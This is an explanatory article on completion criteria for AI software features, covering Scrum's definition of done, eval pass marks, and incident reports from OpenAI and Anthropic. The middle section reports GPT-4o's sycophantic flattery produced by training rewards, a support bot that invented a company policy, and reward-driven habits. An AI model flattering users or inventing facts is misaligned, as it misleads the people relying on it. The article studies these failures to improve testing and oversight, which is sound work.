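# Completion criteria for AI software: documented limitations, monitoring, human oversight and uncertainty communication

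## What is a definition of done, and what does an AI feature add to it?

A definition of done is a list of conditions that a software team agrees on in advance and that all its work must meet before it counts as finished. Typically, all tests must pass, a second developer must have reviewed the code, and the documentation must be up to date. The practice comes from Scrum, a way of organising work in short cycles that Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland developed in the early 1990s, but teams that follow other methods use it too. It developed around software that does the same thing every time it runs. A feature that relies on an AI model may behave differently from one run to the next, and teams that build such features have started to add conditions such as a written record of how the feature fails, monitoring after release with a tested way to roll back, human oversight, and honest information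 for users about how certain an answer is.

### The definition in Scrum

A Scrum team keeps a ranked list of wanted changes, the Product Backlog, and works through it in Sprints, cycles of a month or less. Each usable addition to the product is an Increment. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) describes the definition of done as a formal statement of the condition an Increment is in once it meets the product's quality measures. Work that does not meet the definition is not part of any Increment, and the team cannot release it or present it at the Sprint Review, the meeting where stakeholders look at the results. It goes back to the Product Backlog for the team to consider again. Scrum has no status for nearly finished work, largely so that when a developer reports an item as done, everyone else knows what has happened to it.

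If an organisation has a standard definition of done, all its Scrum teams must follow it as a minimum. If it has none, each team writes one that fits its product, and teams that share a product must share a definition. The team reviews the definition at the end of each Sprint, when it discusses how the work went. Schwaber and Sutherland leave the contents open. The 2020 edition of their *Scrum Guide*, the current official one according to Vizdos's *Scrum Guide Revisions*, has no sample checklist, so a team can add AI criteria without departing from Scrum.

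People often confuse the definition of done with acceptance criteria, which the guide does not mention. An acceptance criterion is a condition that one feature must meet, whereas the definition of done applies to everything the team builds. Kopczyńska, Ochodek and colleagues (2022), in *On the Benefits And Problems Related to Using Definition of Done*, illustrate the difference with an online shop. One acceptance criterion is that the product page can sort its list by price and by name, in both directions. The definition of done requires at least one developer other than the author to review the code, whether it is for the product page, the checkout or anything else.

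A release gate is a point at which set thresholds determine whether a version is released, held or rejected. For example, the shop might try a new version on a small share of its visitors and hold it back if more than one payment in a thousand fails. *What is a Definition of Done?*, a page on the training site Scrum.org, describes the definition of done as covering everything an Increment needs to be fit for release. Whether to release a given version today is a separate decision. Schwaber and Sutherland say that the Sprint Review should never act as the gate, and a team may deliver an Increment before the Sprint ends.

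### What teams put in their definitions

There is little evidence on whether the practice works, and most of it is opinion. Kopczyńska and colleagues collected more than anyone before them; an earlier survey had 20 respondents. Between February and September 2020, they wrote to people they knew and posted an online questionnaire in agile groups on LinkedIn, Facebook and Meetup. They received 276 responses, 137 of them complete, from practitioners in 45 countries. Most of those who dropped out did so after the first question. Respondents each picked one recent project, rated how valuable the definition of done had been to it, and went through lists of 19 possible benefits and 19 possible problems. Twenty-four also shared their definitions.

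Of the 137 respondents, 93% found the practice valuable, including 64% who chose the top rating, "definitely valuable". 92% said it helped assure quality, and 76% believed that fewer bugs reached users, but only 32% thought it saved time on manual testing. These are users' impressions, so the 93% is best read as a satisfaction rate. The researchers did not count defects or compare the projects with others that had no definition of done, and they suspected that the people who finished the questionnaire were those most interested in the subject.

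The 24 definitions are more concrete evidence. They contained 143 items, of which 29 concerned tests, 15 code review, 15 the fulfilment of acceptance criteria, 12 documentation and one monitoring. Three dealt with regulatory compliance, all in the same team's definition. Several teams required that the work reach the production environment, but almost none set requirements for what happened after that. The survey closed more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the sample predates generative AI products, and its one monitoring item reflects what teams required of ordinary software.

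The same respondents reported that it was difficult or slow to verify that items were satisfied in 75% of projects, that some items were imprecise in 70%, and that the definition kept growing without control in 52%. These shares exclude people who answered "I don't know" and include every project where the problem appeared, even if it did little harm. Respondents reported significant damage more often from imprecise items (47%) and uncontrolled growth (41%) than from difficult or slow verification (27%).

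One team's item required that automated tests "are written". Kopczyńska and colleagues objected that it doesn't say how many, and that the team presumably wanted tests that pass. "The assistant gives good answers" would be even vaguer, since people can disagree about whether an answer is good but not about whether a test passes. This vagueness is one reason to be selective about the items an AI feature adds. Another is that a longer list adds to the problem of uncontrolled growth.

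### What an AI feature consists of

Suppose a retailer puts a support assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about refunds from the company's policy documents. The assistant is allowed to issue refunds of up to $50 without human approval. It gives 10,000 answers a day, and 5% of them are wrong. These figures are illustrative.

An assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day and gets 5% of them wrong gives 500 wrong answers a day. Several of the items that Kopczyńska and colleagues collected required that no open defects remain. Read literally, that condition would mean the assistant is never done, so a team that wants to release it needs another way to define good enough.

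*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the parts of a similar refund agent. The central part is the model, a large neural network that continues a text piece by piece. Its input text, the prompt, contains the retailer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the customer's latest message. The system adds data retrieved for the case, here the relevant policy passages and the customer's account history. It also has tools, which are functions that look up an order, issue a refund or pass the case to a person (an escalation). Ordinary code assembles the prompt, checks the model's output against fixed rules and carries out the action.

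The same message from the same customer can lead to different results, and the first reason lies in how models produce text. A model works one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with four candidates for the next token, each of which stands for an action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives them probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software then picks one at random according to these probabilities, so about one run in fifty denies the request. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability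 of a lookup rises to 87% and that of a denial falls to about one in a thousand. The chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one different token can change the tool call, the data that comes back and the final decision.

Developers can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the system take the highest-scoring token every time. Identical prompts can still give different output, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, although many test suites assume they won't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can alter the last digits of a sum. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change that order. If two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding can decide which one the system picks.

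*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are true, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. When the researchers changed the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. How much output varies also depends on the model and the service that runs it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini, a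 small OpenAI model, gave differing outputs at temperature zero about a quarter of the time, and Meta's llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time.

Even with a perfectly repeatable model, the refund assistant's answers would vary because its surroundings change. Someone may edit the returns policy, or an order may move from "shipped" to "delivered" between two identical questions. The model's supplier may also release a new version under the same name without telling customers, a risk that *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists among the sources of changed output. Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise teams to separate differences in wording, which often do not matter, from differences in action, which can cost money. A repeatable assistant can also be wrong, for example by quoting every customer the same incorrect deadline.

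### The longer list

In June 2026 Jeff Gothelf, who writes about product design, proposed a new definition of done for AI features in *What “done” means when you’re shipping AI features*. He compares ordinary software to a vending machine, where you pay, press a button and get the drink you expected. With an AI feature, he argues, the team ships a range of behaviours, some of which it has never seen. Passing tests still matters, but it is no longer enough to show that the work is done. His definition has four parts: the conditions under which the feature behaves well enough, the failures the team has decided to tolerate, monitoring for failures it has not foreseen, and a rollback to an earlier version, which the team has rehearsed.

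For the first part, he wants two sets of criteria for the same feature. Sign-in, billing and navigation keep exact criteria, while those for the model's responses are written as shares of cases. The refund assistant needs both. Its $50 limit is exact, so a functional test, which checks that a given input produces the specified behaviour, can show whether the code blocks a $60 refund. Measuring the quality of its answers requires an eval, a repeatable test that scores the system's output on a set of inputs.

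Before launch, the team writes a plan for the failures it will tolerate. The plan names who handles poor model output, who handles a confusing interface and who handles a public embarrassment. For monitoring, Gothelf wants every AI feature to have a tripwire, which is a metric with a threshold and a response that the team sets in advance. He suggests tracking complaints about tone per thousand sessions, the number of escalations, or the rate of invented facts in a sample that people audit. He also asks teams to actually run the rollback, since they may otherwise not learn that it fails until they need it.

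Gothelf reports, without data, that teams that work this way release fewer features and get fewer support tickets per launch. This is a consultant's observation, and the difference may owe as much to the kind of team that adopts the practice as to the practice itself. Parts of his proposal hold up well against the complaints in the 2020 survey, since anyone can check whether a threshold is written down and whether the rehearsal took place. The criterion "behaves well enough" is much weaker until the team defines it. His summary term, "calibrated", can also confuse readers, because in AI research calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right.

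The four parts mostly concern what the team does with the feature as a whole. A tripwire reacts only after enough cases have gone wrong, and by then the system has already paid some of the refunds. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking consequential actions before the system executes them, particularly when they involve money or customer records. Automatic rules can perform some of these checks. For the rest, the definition has to name a person who can approve, correct or stop what the system does, which makes human oversight a fifth criterion.

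A sixth concerns the customer, who sees one answer and doesn't know the error rate. Yocco (2026), in *Should You Actually Add AI To That?*, warns product teams that users may spend the time an AI feature saves them on checking its results, and asks what users need in order to verify the output. If doubtful answers look the same as solid ones, users must either check everything or trust everything. Communicating uncertainty helps them decide which answers to check.

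For the refund assistant, the six criteria might look like this.

| Criterion | Illustrative condition for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Conditions of good behaviour | It reaches an agreed share of correct answers on questions about the retailer's own refund policy |
| Tolerated failures | The team has listed the known kinds of wrong answer, with an owner and a response for each |
| Monitoring | Staff check a daily sample of answers against a threshold that the team set before release |
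| Rehearsed rollback | The team has switched live traffic back to the previous version and confirmed that it worked |
| Human oversight | An employee decides on refunds above $50 and can suspend the smaller ones |
| Uncertainty communication | The customer sees the policy passage behind an answer, or a plain notice that the assistant found none |

Practitioners disagree about whether the definition of done should include results for users, such as fewer customers having to ask twice. Sutherland co-wrote the Scrum Expansion Pack, a June 2025 supplement to the guide, which has a separate "Definition of Outcome Done" for such results, according to t2informatik's *Scrum Expansion Pack*.

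*AI Impacts On Your Definition of Done* (2026), a post on Scrum.org, adds items on privacy, fairness and compliance with the EU's AI Act to the definition of done for an imaginary learning platform. One item requires human review whenever a user requests it, which a tester can confirm in minutes. Another requires that the product generate no biased or toxic responses. Because the output varies, no finite number of tests can establish this, so a team that adopted the item as written would have another condition it could not verify.

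The post introduces its list with a team that has "started using AI to build the product", but most of the items concern a separate subject, what the product tells its users. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a clear case of building with AI, in which a single developer at the Brazilian bank Itaú worked with AI agents on digital signature software. The agents' prompts were detailed specifications that included acceptance criteria, and each feature ended with a validation step led by people. The difficulties in such work are verifying the generated code and keeping up with the testing and review it creates, which engineers discussed in InfoQ's *AI-Assisted Software Delivery* (2026). A payroll program written entirely by agents may need unusually careful review, but if it always computes the same wage from the same hours, its users need no signal of uncertainty. The retailer's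 refund assistant would need all six criteria even if developers wrote all of its code by hand.

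## Why can an AI feature pass its tests and still fail in use?

Between May 2025 and April 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic published three unusually frank reports on releases that passed their checks and then gave users worse answers. The reports cover seven faults, including a chatbot that flattered people and a coding assistant that kept losing track of its own work. Both companies test more than most teams that build on their models can, so the reports are useful evidence of what testing misses. However, the companies wrote the reports about their own products, and outside reporting contradicts one of the reports on an important point.

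### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, the developers' software scores them, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and the company believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

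Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evals, which use fixed sets of questions, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The safety evals that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. No eval in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

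*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people excessively. Three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, the missing eval is only part of the explanation, because people inside the company had already identified the problem but lacked the authority to stop the release.

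Users complained right away. OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend, decided by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took around 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days. However, the late March version that OpenAI restored was more sycophantic than its reputation suggested. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included the March one. Restoring an even earlier version would have lost the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

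OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and hallucination (invented facts) as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and explain known limitations whenever it announces an update, however small.

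### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

In the second case, in August 2025, Anthropic introduced three bugs into the software that serves its Claude models, but the models themselves did not change. The company runs them on several types of chip and through several cloud platforms. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, explains each bug in detail.

From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. This initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users kept getting worse answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding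 assistant, had at least one misrouted message.

A second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code.

The remaining bug affected how the system picks the next token. The model is too large for one chip, so Anthropic used a fast approximate method to compare scores across many chips and find the most probable tokens. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero. Some operations rounded numbers more coarsely than others, so they gave different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, they released new code that dealt with the rounding and removed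 the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's normal process includes benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by staff, and a first release to a small "canary" group. These did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still count as correct. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like the usual mix of feedback, and the company only opened an investigation late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them to the traffic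 change made that day. Privacy rules that most users would want to keep also slowed the work, since they limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback.

Repairs took from days to weeks. According to a status notice that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, one model, Opus 4.1, was degraded for 56.5 hours, after which Anthropic rolled back the faulty release for that model. Sonnet 4 kept producing stray characters until 2 September. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. It also promised evals that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous quality evals on the servers that customers use, and tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

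### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code surrounds an AI model with standing instructions, tools and settings. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in this surrounding layer. The changes also affected two related products.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the interface sometimes seemed frozen while the model thought. In its evals, medium had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic considered it acceptable and was wrong about what its users wanted. It added notices about how to change the setting, but most people left it at medium, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

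The change of 26 March was meant to save time and money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. As the model lost the record of its reasons, users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The faulty code passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than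 a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. When they later had two Claude models review the faulty code along with the relevant surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Then, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

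Anthropic's own evals initially failed to reproduce the quality problems reported in Claude Code, and the company published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* by LeadDev argues that developers need information during an incident more than they need a thorough account afterwards. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an earlier audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's report does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match.

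Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version as customers. It promised to run a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It will also hold any change that might reduce quality for a waiting period, then release it gradually.

### Why the checks missed the faults

A fault can double the error rate for the customers it affects and still barely change the average. Suppose a fault like the routing bug affects 0.8% of the refund assistant's 10,000 daily answers and raises their error rate from 5% to 10% (illustrative figures again). Of the 80 affected answers, 8 are now wrong instead of 4, and the day's total rises from 500 wrong answers to 504. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 22 in either direction (√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 22, if errors are independent), so even a team that graded every answer could not detect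 the increase from the total. If the fault spread to 16% of answers, the total would rise to 580, which the team would notice if it graded them all. But a daily sample of 200 answers would contain, on average, 11.6 errors instead of 10, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The faults also depended on how changes interacted with existing bugs. Anthropic's workaround had hidden an unknown bug, and its traffic change of 29 August made an existing bug far more common. Few teams would think to rerun their quality evals after changing how requests are spread across servers, because that does not look like a change to the AI. A definition of done that requires evals only after a prompt edit or a model switch would have allowed the traffic change to ship without them.

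In all three cases, complaints revealed much of what monitoring is meant to detect. Microsoft's records suggest that this was common in the early years of generative AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at the company from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. One of the automatic monitors in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, but a fluent wrong answer does not count as a failed call. Of the severe incidents that the researchers analysed closely, 14.5% involved invalid output from a service that had run without an error.

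These figures are old, and 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, so unfinished monitoring probably explains some of the difference. The study still gives teams a reason not to dismiss complaints as noise. In the AI services, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported. In other services, the false alarm rate was slightly lower for monitors than for people.

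### A support bot that invented a rule

A better comparison for the retailer is Cursor, Anysphere's coding assistant, which used an AI bot named Sam to answer support emails. In April 2025, some Cursor users were being logged out when they switched devices. One wrote to support, and Sam replied that the logouts were intentional because Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Cursor had no such policy. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm caused by AI systems, records that customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

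These accounts come from outside the company, so it is hard to tell what Anysphere had tested. Fortune's coverage noted that Air Canada's chatbot had already made a similar error, telling customers about a refund policy that did not exist. A team can prepare for this kind of error by including questions in its eval set that the company's documents do not answer, and checking that the assistant admits it has no answer or passes the case to a person. An eval set built only from existing policies would miss the error because every question in it would have an answer, while the customers most likely to write in often have a problem that nobody has documented yet.

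### Which criteria could have caught the faults

The table lists a check that might have caught each of the seven faults in the three reports. Because a test is easy to design once the fault is known, the last column gives a judgement, based on the published facts, of whether the company had reason to think of that check at the time.

| Fault | In use | Check that might have caught it | Foreseeable? |
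|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24–29 April 2025 | A sycophancy eval that can block a release | Yes, OpenAI's own rules named the behaviour |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025; fix deployed on 4 September, rollout to Anthropic's own platforms complete by 16 September | Quality evals on live servers, with separate results for each server type | Partly |
| Stray characters | 25 August–2 September 2025 | A test for characters that do not fit the language of the prompt | Hardly |
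| Wrong token selection | From 26 August 2025; last rollback on 12 September | A comparison with the exact method across many batch sizes | Partly, engineers had known of a related fault since December 2024 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March–7 April 2026 | An agreed limit on lost quality, and a trial with some users first | Yes, the evals showed the loss |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March–10 April 2026 | A test that resumes an idle session and continues for several turns | Yes, the change was about idle sessions |
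| Limit on answer length | 16–20 April 2026 | A broader set of evals for each new instruction | Partly |

The case for an extra criterion is strongest for sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and Anthropic had built an eval for it in 2022. But the new version might have passed a test that only measured whether it was much worse than its predecessor, because the March version was already sycophantic. OpenAI would have needed a fixed limit on acceptable sycophancy.

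OpenAI might also have given its testers the power to hold a release, which is a form of human oversight. That would have worked in April 2025. But experienced testers probably feel that something is off about many versions that turn out to be fine. OpenAI has not published how often this happens, so nobody can say how many good releases such a rule would delay for each bad one it stops.

The idle-session bug looks like the clearest case for an ordinary functional test. Anthropic changed what happens after an hour's pause, and a tester could have paused for an hour and then sent several messages. But the display change that hid the bug from staff might also have hidden it from this tester, unless the test had examined the data Claude Code was sending to the model. The broader evals might not have stopped the limit on answer length. A team that runs dozens of evals will see some scores fall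 by chance, and could easily dismiss a 3% drop on one of them. Chance is a less likely explanation here, though, because the score fell for two models.

Anyone can now write a test for stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer, but before August 2025 this would have been one of countless possible faults to test for. For faults like this, Gothelf's demand for monitoring and a rehearsed rollback is more realistic than a longer list of tests, because it limits how long the fault lasts. It also requires a quick way to match a rise in complaints with recent changes, which Anthropic lacked in August 2025. A team could keep a dated log of every change, including changes to servers and settings, next to its complaint figures. The retailer might use a spreadsheet for this.

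### Whether the companies kept their promises

OpenAI later added the missing sycophancy eval. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the model that replaced it scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The result from real users is more convincing because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn to do well on a score without improving as much elsewhere. In May, OpenAI had described emotional reliance on the chatbot as a research topic that was not yet part of its release process. Its safety report for GPT-5.1, released that November, included an eval for it. The faster GPT-5.1 model did slightly worse on this eval than the version before it.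 OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway, so including an eval in the release process does not guarantee that a worse score will stop a release.

Examples of the promise about known limitations being kept are harder to find. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists possible uneven sound quality and noises resembling adverts or background music as known limitations of the voice update of 7 June 2025. The entries for small updates to the company's Instant models in February, March and May 2026 describe improvements but list no known limitations, although OpenAI may disclose some elsewhere.

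The same notes include one clear success for monitoring. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content, which OpenAI already counted. The notes also include a failure much like Anthropic's. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 and shortened a third by mistake, which it corrected on 4 February. Comparing the third setting's intended value with its actual one would have been enough to detect the mistake.

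Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written in July by a group that included former US government technology officials, objected that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes, had not arranged independent verification, and had not disclosed its thresholds for release.

In 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality evals on its servers continuously, and its 2026 incident partly tested that promise. This time the company could immediately rule out the servers as the cause, as one would hope, although it does not say how it knew. The new faults were in the product around the model, where its evals were again too narrow. InfoQ also mentions a Reddit user who claimed that Claude Code still contained instructions to be brief after the announced reversal. That is one person's reading of a long prompt, but it is a reason to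 check what users actually receive after a rollback.

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, another behaviour that nobody was measuring. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that staff first checked for this in November 2025, after users had complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher asked for the two words to be included in the search. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The cause was again a reward in training. This one was for an optional "Nerdy" personality, and it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to answers that did not use the personality.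 OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but it had already started training GPT-5.5. Employees who tested that model in the company's coding tool noticed the same habit and added an instruction to suppress it.

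## How do you set a pass mark for output that varies?

An acceptance criterion for ordinary software usually has the form "when the user enters X, the system returns Y". That works for the $50 limit but not for "my parcel came late, what can I get back?", because customers can ask this in hundreds of ways and the refund assistant can word a correct reply in hundreds more. For such cases, Gothelf suggests a criterion in which 80% of the inputs in a category get a response that meets a stated quality bar, while the other 20% fail in a way that is "degraded but not embarrassing".

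The refund assistant's pass mark might require that at least 95% of answers to policy questions give the right conditions, deadline and amount. The rest may leave out a detail or pass the customer to an employee, but fewer than one answer in a thousand may promise money that the policy does not allow. (These figures are illustrative, like the assistant's others.) Teams can easily forget the limit on false promises. Without it, an assistant that unnecessarily hands over 5% of its cases, which is a nuisance, would get the same 95% score as one that invents refund rights in 5% of its answers, which costs the retailer money.

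The team should agree on the figures before it sees any results. A practitioner's guide on tianpan.co warns against measuring a finished feature and then writing a criterion it already meets. It recommends writing down a floor below which the team won't release, whatever the schedule, along with a target and an ambition for later versions. Otherwise the team may release at the floor when everyone thought they were working towards the target.

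### What keeps an exact test

Anything that ordinary code decides keeps its exact test, including sign-in, the $50 limit and the rule that customers can only see their own orders. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), the model proposes an action, and code outside the model authorises and executes it. A team can then test the limit without the model by giving the code a made-up request for $51 and checking that no money moves. The limit still holds if a customer persuades the model to ignore its instructions.

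Exact tests can also cover the data the model receives. Song wrote a function that divides electricity demand among data centres, and ran it with one site's record missing. A common coding shortcut turned the missing record into a capacity of zero, so the function reported an unsupported shortage of 200 kilowatts. Similarly, if the order database timed out and the code passed on "no orders found", the refund assistant would wrongly tell the customer that the order did not exist. A functional test with a failed lookup would catch this.

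### Building the eval set

The rest of the assistant's behaviour needs an eval set. A product manager whose team builds AI features for online whiteboards at the software company Atlassian recommends that the set match the expected mix of real requests, including vague and half-finished ones, and contain few near-duplicates. For privacy reasons, the team could not use customers' prompts, so it collected examples from colleagues' use, brainstorming sessions and synthetic prompts.

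Song adds some safeguards. At least two experts label a sample of cases independently, and if they keep disagreeing, the rule is probably ambiguous and needs rewriting. Developers can't see part of the set, so they can't tune the prompt to it. If someone opens one of these cases to investigate a fault, the team moves it to the ordinary set and replaces it.

Both sources tell teams to add a test case whenever they discover a new kind of failure. This is sensible, but if half the set consists of past failures, a score of 95% no longer estimates the share of customers who get a right answer. A team could keep a random sample of real or realistic questions to estimate that share, and a separate, growing set of difficult cases to check for particular faults. The calculations below apply to the random sample.

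### How many cases are enough

Suppose that employees grade the assistant's answers to 100 randomly chosen questions and find 95 correct. Another 100 questions might have given 92 or 98. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The textbook method gives 90.7% to 99.3% here, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred cases. One alternative is the Wilson interval:

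(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

*p̂* is the share of cases that passed, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 95 passes in 100, Wilson's formula gives about 88.8% to 97.8%. At 10,000 answers a day, that means between about 220 and 1,120 wrong answers. The choice of method matters most near 0% and 100%. *LatentMD* (2026), which measures formatting failures in generated text, gives the example of 180 identical results in 180 cases. The textbook interval is then 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty, while Wilson's is 97.9% to 100%.

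Testing for severe failures takes more cases, because the team wants to show that they are very rare. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 cases, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 3%. Seeing no severe failures in 100 cases is therefore still consistent with a rate of up to about 3%, or 300 severe failures a day. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a severe failure.

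| Cases | 95% interval if 95% pass | Upper limit on severe failures if none occurs | Severe failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88.8–97.8% | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 91.9–96.9% | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 93.5–96.2% | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 94.2–95.7% | 0.1% | 10 |

The team must also decide whether the observed share of correct answers or the lower end of its interval has to reach the pass mark, say 95%. If the team uses the observed share, an assistant that is right 92% of the time will still score 95 or more out of 100 in about 18% of attempts. If it uses the lower end of the interval, even 99 out of 100 fails, because the interval starts at 94.6%. An assistant that is right 97% of the time would then get the required perfect score in only about one attempt in twenty, so the team would nearly always reject an assistant whose true accuracy is above the pass mark.

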